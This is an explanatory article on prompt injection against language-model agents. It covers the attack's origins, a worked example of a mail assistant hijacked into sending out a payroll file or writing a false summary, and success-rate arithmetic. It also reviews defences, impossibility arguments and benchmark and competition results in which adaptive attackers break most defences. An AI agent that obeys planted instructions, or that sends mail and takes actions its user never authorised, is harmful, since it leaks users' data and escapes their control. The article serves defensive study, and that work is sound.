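# Prompt injection: whether it is solved, and whether restricted capabilities and human review can stand in for a solution

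## What prompt injection is, and what it would mean to solve it

Prompt injection is an attack in which text makes a large language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. A large language model is a program that takes in text (its prompt) and produces more text; ChatGPT runs on one. The attack matters most for agents, language models that work in steps and call tools to do things like read files, send mail or run code. An agent may read web pages, incoming mail and shared documents as it works. Much of this is untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than the user or the operator (the organisation that runs the agent) may have written. A hijacked agent is one that acts on an instruction an attacker planted in that content.

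The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates direct from indirect prompt injection by what the attacker controls. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's user and types in text that overrides the application developer's instructions. NIST calls a direct attack a jailbreak when it is meant to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. In indirect injection, the attacker controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model takes in while working for someone else. The attacker need not use the system at all, and the user is usually the victim and has done nothing unusual.

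### Where the idea came from

The name "prompt injection" spread after the software engineer Simon Willison proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022. GPT-3 was a language model that OpenAI let other companies build on for a fee. The day before Willison's post, Riley Goodside had shown that a GPT-3 prompt for translating text could be made to return a sentence chosen by an attacker instead of the translation. Willison pointed out that developers were building such programs by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into a single string. He later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with using the phrase earlier, on 13 May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* says that the company had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May.

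Academic work followed in November with *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which studied two attacks on GPT-3 that needed only simple handwritten inputs. Goal hijacking turns the model to a different task, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Both attacks assumed a malicious user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". It argued that when an application fetches text from elsewhere, having the model process that text is comparable to running a stranger's program. Research has since shifted toward indirect injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025, of which 17 concern direct injection and 20 indirect.

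Prompt injection becomes dangerous when the model has tools that let it search, send and delete on someone's behalf. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, observed that a translation program does little harm when a user tricks it and no one else sees the output.

### The mail assistant

An assistant might have tools to read a user's mail, search the user's files and send mail in the user's name. The user asks it to summarise the inbox. In one of the messages, a stranger asks the assistant to forward the payroll file to an outside address.

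Products of this kind date back to at least 2023. Willison's post from that year discussed a prototype phone assistant, built by Justin Alvey, that searched its owner's mail and sent replies. Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can simply write to a mailbox, which makes it an easy place to leave an instruction.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may fetch reference material, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. It then generates a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software executes the call, and the result joins the agent's context, the accumulated text that the model works from at each step. Then the loop begins again. If the stranger's message succeeds, the loop runs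 like this:

| Pass | What enters the model | What the model proposes | What the software executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt and the user's request for a summary | Read the inbox | Fetches the messages |
| 2 | All of the above, plus the messages, including the stranger's | Search the files for the payroll file | Finds the file and returns it |
| 3 | All of the above, plus the payroll file | Send the file to the outside address | Sends the mail |
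| 4 | All of the above, plus a notice that the mail has gone | A summary of the inbox | Shows the summary to the user |

An assistant that resists the injection goes straight from reading the messages to writing the summary. In the hijacked run, the file leaves in pass 3. The model writes a proposal to send it, and the mail software carries the proposal out. Every call uses a tool that the user granted, and the user may still see an ordinary summary at the end.

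The stranger could also have made a request that needs no extra tool call. Greshake and colleagues list wrong email summaries among the possible effects of indirect injection, and this assistant is supposed to write summaries. If the planted text makes the assistant report a false payment deadline, it still only reads the inbox and writes its summary, as usual. This is a permitted-action attack, which uses only actions the rules allow.

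### Attack success rate

A language model's output is partly random, so the same message may hijack the assistant on one run and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. This rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1%, ten emails give the attacker a chance of about 10%, a hundred emails about 63%, and three hundred about 95%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of prompts needed for near-certain success at roughly 1/*p*, but that is the average number needed for a first success, and near-certainty takes about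 three times as many.

How testers compute the rate matters too. The same paper says they usually run a collection of attacks and count the share that succeed, but it recommends using the probability that a given attack reaches its goal. These measures can differ greatly. If a collection of a hundred attacks has a 1% success rate, each attack might work one time in a hundred, or one attack might work every time while the others never work. In the second case, an attacker who finds the working attack needs to send only one email.

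Attacks also differ in whether the attacker can respond to the defence. In a static attack the tester fixes the text in advance, while in an adaptive attack the tester studies the particular defence and revises the text against it. Real attackers can revise, so a low success rate for static attacks may be poor evidence of how well a defence would hold up against them. Wang and colleagues see a related gap in the literature, where 14 of the 37 attack papers they cover generate texts by automated search but existing defences and benchmarks still test mainly against templates. Automated and adaptive attacks are not quite the same, since a person can revise an attack by hand and a text found by search can end up in a fixed test set. But testing a defence only against templates leaves out both automated and adaptive attacks.

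### Three meanings of "solved"

People who call prompt injection solved, or insoluble, may mean any of three things by a solution. The first is immunity, a guarantee that the model never obeys text planted by an attacker. The second is deterrence, where the model obeys planted text so rarely that attackers gain nothing by trying. The third is bounded harm, where the system cannot do serious damage even when the model obeys.

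Willison (2022) had immunity in mind when he wrote, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, that he knew how to beat many other exploits but had no idea how to beat this one reliably. He argued the following year that a filter that stops 95% of attacks does not meet this standard, because attackers will look for the other 5% and probably share what they find. Testing cannot establish immunity either, because it covers only the texts that somebody thought to try. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that developers will ever have a guarantee against prompt injection like the one they have against SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He explains why in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

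Immunity is also hard to define. The mail assistant cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a message, because the user may ask it to follow one, such as whatever the manager's last email requests. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, and say that many defences and benchmarks overlook them. An immune assistant would have to follow the manager's request, which the user has authorised, and ignore the stranger's, though both arrive as text in the same inbox.

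Deterrence depends on what an attack costs and what the attacker stands to gain. On average, an attempt pays when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success is worth to the attacker, and *c* is what an attempt costs. If an email costs a tenth of a cent to send and the payroll file is worth $1,000 (both numbers are invented), the attack stops paying only when *p* falls below one in a million. Preparing a good attack may cost far more than sending it, which helps the defender. For this reason, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* counts an attack's complexity as part of its practicality. But an attacker who wants one particular person's files, and does not care about money, may accept very poor odds.

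OpenAI has publicly given up on immunity to prompt injection but hopes for something closer to deterrence. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) concerns an agent that views pages, clicks and types in a web browser as the user would. OpenAI conceded, as Fortune (2025) reported, that this mode "expands the security threat surface". It compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but according to Gizmodo it also expected that responding quickly to new attacks would "materially reduce real-world risk over time". This aim is weaker than deterrence because OpenAI doesn't specify a level of risk at which attackers would give up.

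A designer who aims for bounded harm assumes that the assistant will obey the attacker and asks what could happen next. David C's answer is the worst that could follow from giving an attacker direct access to the agent's tools. In the mail assistant's case, the attacker could read the user's mail, search the files and write to anyone in the user's name. Removing the sending tool would keep the payroll file from leaving by mail even if the message completely deceived the model, but it would not prevent a false summary. A claim of bounded harm therefore depends on which harms somebody has judged serious. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

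Containment means limiting the harm a hijacked agent can do, without relying on the model to resist. Human review of an agent's actions has the same aim, and neither makes the model less likely to obey an attacker. If the assistant proposes to forward a file to an attacker in half of all attempts, and a rule or a person blocks the email every time, a tester who counts proposals will report a 50% success rate, while one who counts emails sent will report zero. Limiting harm can also deter some attackers, who may lose interest if they keep failing. But making hijackings rare does not limit the harm each one can do, so an agent with wide powers can still do great damage the one time it obeys.

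### Where a defence can act

A defence can act at three points between the arrival of the stranger's message and the moment the file is sent out. The first is the model. Developers may be able to train it to ignore planted text, and they can help by filtering its input or marking which parts are data.

The next is a policy check, also called a reference monitor, which is ordinary program code outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call by fixed rules. A rule for the mail assistant might let attachments go only to people in the user's address book. If the code looks only at the address and the attachment, no wording in the stranger's message can make it allow an attachment to anyone else. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a message the user wanted from one the user did not want if both are going to a permitted address.

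The last point is an approval request, where the agent pauses until a person allows or refuses an action it proposes. Willison recommended this in 2023 for actions that might be dangerous. For example, the assistant should show the user the text of an email before sending it. He said this protection was imperfect but would help against the more obvious attacks.

The person who answers, the reviewer, may be the user or a member of the operator's staff, and the two know different things. Users know what they asked for. Someone who wanted a summary has good reason to be puzzled by a request to send out the payroll file, but is also in the middle of a task and wants it finished. In a customer-service department, by contrast, an employee might check an agent's draft replies before they go to customers. The employee knows the company's rules but has to work out from the record what each customer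 wanted, and may read many drafts in a row.

Who should review also depends on who is attacking. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and will approve the result, so only the operator's side can refuse it. In the mail assistant example, the user could lose the file and is the only person who knows for certain that they didn't ask the assistant to send it.

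## Why language models follow planted instructions, and whether training can stop it

A language model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted to numbers. For the mail assistant, the developer's instructions come first, then the user's request, then the text of the messages, including the stranger's. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and calculates again. The calculation works the same way for every token, no matter who wrote it.

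The software does label the parts, with one marker before the user's turn and another before anything a tool returns. But the markers are also tokens, and the model's design doesn't force it to treat the text after one marker differently from the text after another. Training only makes this likely. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a competition for attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts in predicting the next. Planted text can take weight away from the system prompt.

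In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model has assigned to a piece of text. The role depended more on how the text sounded than on its label. A command in a web page could register as a user's message because it was written like one, even though the software had labelled it as tool output. The degree of confusion, measured before the model wrote any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

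### Why the database fix does not carry over

SQL injection, an older attack on databases, also depends on confusing instructions with data. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A web page that looks up customers might paste whatever name a visitor types into a query. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a query with an empty slot where the name belongs. The database interprets the query before filling the slot, so it can compare the visitor's text with the names in its table but cannot run it. David C explains that this holds whatever the visitor types.

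A language model has no separate step for identifying its instructions before it reads the data. To summarise the stranger's message, the mail assistant has to process its words, and they influence the next token through the same calculation as the user's request. David C argues that there is no "data" or "instruction" inside a model, only "next token". He sees detectors, training and marking as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

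David C would rather class prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused-deputy flaw, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the risk and should plan for some of it to remain.

SQL injection took a long time to bring under control, even though a complete fix was available. The attack is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010, and became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

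His argument concerns guarantees. It doesn't show how rare successful attacks could become with good training, which is a matter for experiment.

### Training, marking and detection

One approach is to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. Developers produce examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and train the model to follow the higher-ranked one. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024. Researchers are still producing training data for it, such as *IH-Challenge* (2026), which is meant for frontier models.

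Spotlighting marks the untrusted text without changing the model. For example, the application might wrap each email in delimiters and tell the model that anything inside them is data. David C cites Microsoft's finding that this kind of marking makes injection harder. A related technique, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

SecAlign uses preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to an input containing planted instructions. One answer does what the user asked, the other does what the attacker asked, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. StruQ, an earlier method, only gave the model good answers to copy. In SecOPD, published in 2026, a teacher model receives the input with the planted text removed, while the model being trained receives the input with that text included and writes its own answer. Training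 then moves that model's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest comparison of these defences, by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They had a stake in the result because PIPETTE is also the name of their own training method. They used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. They ran five static attacks, with one attempt on each of 420 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. They also ran two adaptive attacks on 40 pairings, in which an attacking model revised its text after each failure. The table gives the average for the static attacks and the result of the stronger adaptive attack.

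| Model | Defence | Static attacks, one attempt | Adaptive attack, up to 248 attempts | Ordinary tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 13.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 17.7% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
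| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction hierarchy | 47.3% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in hierarchy and PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD and PIPETTE perform almost equally well against static attacks, but their results differ against the adaptive attack. Meta-SecAlign cut successful static attacks on Llama by more than 90%, yet the adaptive attacker still broke 5 of the 40 pairings, compared with 7 on the undefended model. GPT-OSS-20B did badly on both tests despite its instruction hierarchy, although these figures don't show how it would have done without one.

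Marking helped less than training. He et al. tested it on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. Without a defence, static attacks hijacked the model 33.3% of the time. Spotlighting reduced this only to 29.1%, and sandwiching to 17.1%.

Detectors work outside the model, reading incoming text and flagging suspected injections before the agent acts on them. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard reduced the average success rate of static attacks to 3.3%, and DataSentinel reduced it to 23.4%. Meta's PromptGuard stopped two of the five attacks but let another succeed in 31.2% of attempts. When these detectors flag an email or document, they also discard all of it, including whatever the user needed. With PromptGuard, the agent completed 25.5% of users' tasks while under attack, compared with 44.5% with no defence. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection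 in endless ways.

### Why more training attacks did not mean a better defence

To train a model to resist injections, developers need a supply of them. They often have an attacking model write injections for practice tasks and reward it whenever one hijacks the target model. They save the injections that work, then train the target to finish its tasks with those injections present. An attacking model that hijacks the target on more tasks would seem to supply a better training set.

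He and colleagues tested this with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and found 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the PISmith-trained copy on 19 of 40 test tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy on 11.

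PISmith's collection also gave the weaker defence in two of three further setups, which used another model or another training method. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* opened with the finding that the larger collection did worse in three of four tests. Outside the first test, though, the gaps were small. PISmith's collection did worse by 11 tasks to 10 and by 8 to 6, and better by 5 to 6. The results show that a larger collection can fail to help, but they are weaker evidence that it does harm.

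He and colleagues suspect that the tools keep reusing the same tricks. Because a tool is rewarded for succeeding, its training does little to push it toward new tricks once it has one that works. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in the text, so a reworded version of an old trick can count as new. A model trained on thousands of versions of a few tricks may learn to resist only those few.

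To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a small dictionary of basic strategies, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks. If a tool keeps discovering useful strategies, its score should rise as it collects more attacks. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or declined gradually from early on.

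PIPETTE builds this score into the attacking model's reward. A successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − *E*, where *E* is how well the known strategies already explain it, so repeating an old trick earns almost no bonus. A failed attack earns none. With this change, the score on the separate attacks reached about 0.60, and the resulting collection gave the strongest defence in all four setups. It was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of size. He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause, and they have not checked the scoring language model against human judges.

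How a developer trains the defending model also matters. A simple scoring scheme gives the agent 1 point if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that stops work whenever it meets something suspicious gets the same 0 as one that sends the payroll file to an attacker, and the score doesn't show where either went wrong.

PIPETTE therefore trains the agent to check, in its written reasoning before it acts, whether the latest content contains any attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. PIPETTE also scores each token the agent writes after the planted text. The developer, who knows where that text is, calculates the token's probability twice, once with an added note telling the model to ignore the planted text and once with a note telling it to obey. The score is log(*p*<sub>ignore</sub> /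 *p*<sub>obey</sub>), which is positive when the token is more likely with the note to ignore the text.

On Qwen3-4B, the simple scheme with PIPETTE's collection cut the success rate of one static attack from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks and token scores lowered it to 1.4%. They had a larger effect on the agent's usefulness, raising the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 59.8% to 65.0%. The original model completed 61.9%.

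Static attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts against three of the four finished PIPETTE models, and in 2.2% against the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. Adaptive attackers with about 250 tries succeeded on between 0% and 10% of the 40 pairings, depending on the model and the attack. Help Net Security notes that the team chose these 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rate on ordinary tasks may well be lower.

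A real attacker could also be stronger. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, although He and colleagues assume that an attacker would know which defence is in use. They say that a larger budget might break more tasks. Forty tasks is also a small sample. Even if a defence held on all 40 randomly chosen tasks, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

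### When legitimacy depends on context

PIPETTE's second check is whether an action serves a goal the user authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026) that an agent may be unable to tell. One of their examples is an email requesting a travel refund and stating that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real. If it ignores all such statements, it will reject genuine requests too.

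The refund is a context-dependent task. Most benchmarks overlook such tasks, so a defence can score well on those benchmarks by making the agent disregard what it reads. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark that includes context-dependent tasks and tested eight defences on it. None combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their argument on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to her doctor but not to her employer. The norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. The paper applies the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker can give a false answer to any of them that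 would make the action appropriate if it were true.

The formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker made up the approval. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability *q*. It refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *q* and pays the attacker with probability *q*, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. Training can change *q*, but reducing one error probability increases the other by the same amount.

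This argument depends on the two situations looking identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove such pairs will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. An agent that can look up the approval in the department's records can tell the forged case from the genuine one. They expect some such pairs to remain, since attackers can invent endless contexts and each means of verification covers only some of them.

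The experiment tested two Meta detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made a neutral request. The paper measures how well the detectors told them apart using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen email with the authority claim a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Prompt Guard's AUROC was 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2's was 0.59.

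This is a poor result, but neither detector was built to do what the test required. A claim of authority is an attack only if it is false, and a detector cannot determine that from the email alone. The scores show that detectors of this kind offer no protection against false claims in ordinary business language, but they do not measure how well the same detectors catch cruder injections.

The researchers also gave the emails to two agents whose user had authorised them only to read, for example by asking for a summary. Llama-3.3-70B still sent a reply in 54.0% of cases when the email claimed authority and 49.8% when it did not. For SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, the figures were 88.2% and 85.1%. The authority claim made little difference to either model. Both mostly failed by replying when nobody had asked them to, which is a more basic fault than being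 deceived by a clever forgery. The paper suggests that SecAlign's training may have dealt only with more obvious injections. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 of those, written by people for a public challenge, but SecAlign reported 54.6% of them to the user, compared with 89.8% for the original model.

False context worked more often once an attacker could adapt it. An attacking model received the system prompt of a mail assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It got the assistant to send an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, while the original attack emails had succeeded in 0.67%.

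### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, offered a mathematical proof in April that one kind of defence can never be complete. The proof concerns wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Each prompt *x* has a score *f*(*x*) for how badly the model behaves in response, and counts as safe if the score is below a threshold *τ*. The wrapper turns *x* into *D*(*x*). According to the theorem, no wrapper can have all of these properties:

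- Continuity: similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < *τ*.
- Completeness: every prompt is safe after rewriting, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < *τ* for all *x*.

The theorem also assumes that the score changes smoothly from prompt to prompt, that some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece.

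A simple case shows why the properties conflict. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, because they are safe. If it is continuous, it must then leave 0.5 unchanged too, and 0.5 is not below the threshold. A wrapper that sent every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 would jump at 0.5, so it would not be continuous.

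The prompt that gets through in this proof is exactly on the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues concede that the theorem is true but harmless if the model's response there is a polite refusal. They also prove that a whole region of prompts can stay unsafe, but this result also requires bad behaviour to increase faster at the boundary than ℓ(*K* + 1), where *K* limits how far apart the wrapper can push two similar prompts and ℓ is the most the score can change per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt.

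Real prompts probably don't meet the assumptions, because a prompt is a string of tokens and there is nothing halfway between one string and the next. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always fit a continuous surface through a finite set of observed prompts. However, the point the theorem finds on this surface may not match any text an attacker could send. They also prove that, for finite sets, a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is not much of a drawback, since the filter is supposed to remove attacks.

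The team checked its proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so a logical error is unlikely. But this check can't establish that the assumptions fit language models. The team's experiments measured how models handled requests for unsafe content and did not involve agents reading planted text.

According to the paper, the theorem does not rule out training, changes to the model's architecture, filters that block a prompt outright, checks on the model's output, or human review. It therefore does not apply to SecAlign and PIPETTE, which are training methods, or to a detector that discards a flagged email, even though the paper's introduction lists input classifiers among the defences it addresses.

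### Whether "never zero" means unsafe

People fall for forged approvals too, yet accounts departments pay the right people most of the time. A clerk who receives a perfect forgery is in the same position as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's agent, and the same arithmetic applies. Companies have the clerk phone the department head, or require a second signature for large sums, rather than looking for clerks whom nobody can fool. The phone call provides evidence that the forger does not control, and the second signature forces the forger to fool two people.

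This reply refutes the claim that a deceivable agent can never be part of a safe system, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't make that claim. They say their argument does not make defences futile, and some of their own results show that clearer rules help. In one test without an attacker, agents received an email thread that mixed a permitted internal task with an outside message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user said that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

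But the comparison with people gives little reason to hope that training alone will be enough, because the phone call and the second signature both lie outside the clerk's own judgement. Attacks on agents are also easier to reuse than attacks on clerks. A forger who has fooled one clerk has to start again with the next, whereas many companies may run the same model. An attack written for one model can even work on others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on three other models, and the emails worked in 63% to 93% of cases.

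Neither impossibility argument can be used to predict how often attacks will succeed. The trilemma guarantees only that some prompt lies on the threshold, and the argument from context depends on how many requests the agent cannot verify. A success rate that is never zero could be one in ten or one in ten million, and whether either is safe depends on the number of attempts and the harm each success does. If a company gave a mail assistant to 10,000 employees and each received one hostile email, a success rate of 0.5% would mean about 50 hijacked assistants. These might produce 50 false summaries if they can only write summaries, or give away the payroll file if they can search files and send mail.

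## How often attacks still succeed, in tests and in use

The strongest attacker in He et al. broke Meta-SecAlign on 12.5% of tasks. Another research team, using a stronger attacker and a different set-up, broke it on 96%. Both figures can be right, because an attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill, the number of tries and what the testers count as a success.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

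*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that He and colleagues used, in which an agent works with simulated accounts. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while an attacker has planted text in one of the emails to make the agent send the calendar to an outside server. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings at more than 900.

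The attacker's text is placed in realistic content that a stranger could have written, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money as the attacker wanted. This avoids relying on a language model to judge the result, since that model can also be fooled. These checks work best when the attacker's goal is to change something in the accounts, and less well when it is to put a false sentence in a summary.

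AgentDojo also gives the agent each of the attacker's goals as an ordinary request from the user. If the agent can't send the calendar to a server even when its user asks, it fails to do so for an attacker because it lacks the ability, so a weak model can look safe without resisting attacks.

Test settings can also hide weaknesses. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. This makes results easier to repeat, but an attack that would work one time in twenty at ordinary settings will probably be recorded as a failure.

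The larger problem is with the attacks themselves, which AgentDojo described in 2024 as relatively simple and which anyone can download. A developer can train a model to resist those texts, or others like them, and bring the score close to zero without making the model much harder for a determined person to hijack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in July 2026 that its models had reached the top of most public benchmarks. It has stopped reporting one of them, Agent Red Teaming, because the results no longer distinguished between models.

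### What adaptive attackers did to twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each one, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Ten of the defences deal with prompt injection at least in part. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks.

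| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording that a computer search has selected | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
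| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Gives a model a secret test that planted text should disrupt | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, and Meta-SecAlign let through 2%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

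These percentages are best read as the share of test cases that an attacker with a great deal of computing power can eventually break, not as the chance that a single email works. The researchers assumed such an attacker because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. In contrast, He and colleagues allowed at most 248 tries by a small attacking model, which probably explains much of the gap between their result for Meta-SecAlign and this one.

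When attacking detectors, some of the attackers also had help that a stranger would lack, because they saw the detector's confidence score after each try and could tell whether they were getting closer. Each defence was tested on the benchmark from its original paper, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

People did even better than the automated attackers. In the study's online contest, more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A defence that withstands automated testing may therefore still fail against human attackers.

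Combining detectors did not stop the attacks in these experiments. Nasr and colleagues still considered detectors somewhat useful, because they can stop unsophisticated attackers with few resources spent on defence. None of the 12 defences works by restricting what an agent's tools can do, so the results don't show how well such fixed limits work.

### The Gray Swan competition

Most of those defences ran on research models or older commercial ones. A public competition held by the security company Gray Swan, with a $40,000 prize pool, gives a broader view of commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

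In 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for jobs such as online shopping or home automation. In 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Participants could write only one piece of the material the agent would read. In one scenario, which is a permitted-action attack, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

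Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of 19,600 attempts) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of 12,000). The organisers calculated the final rates from 37 scenarios, leaving out a first wave of four. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

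More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a correlation too weak to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded less often on Kimi K2 (4.8% of the time). A model's developer was a better predictor of its safety, and the Claude and GPT families were much more resistant to attack than the others.

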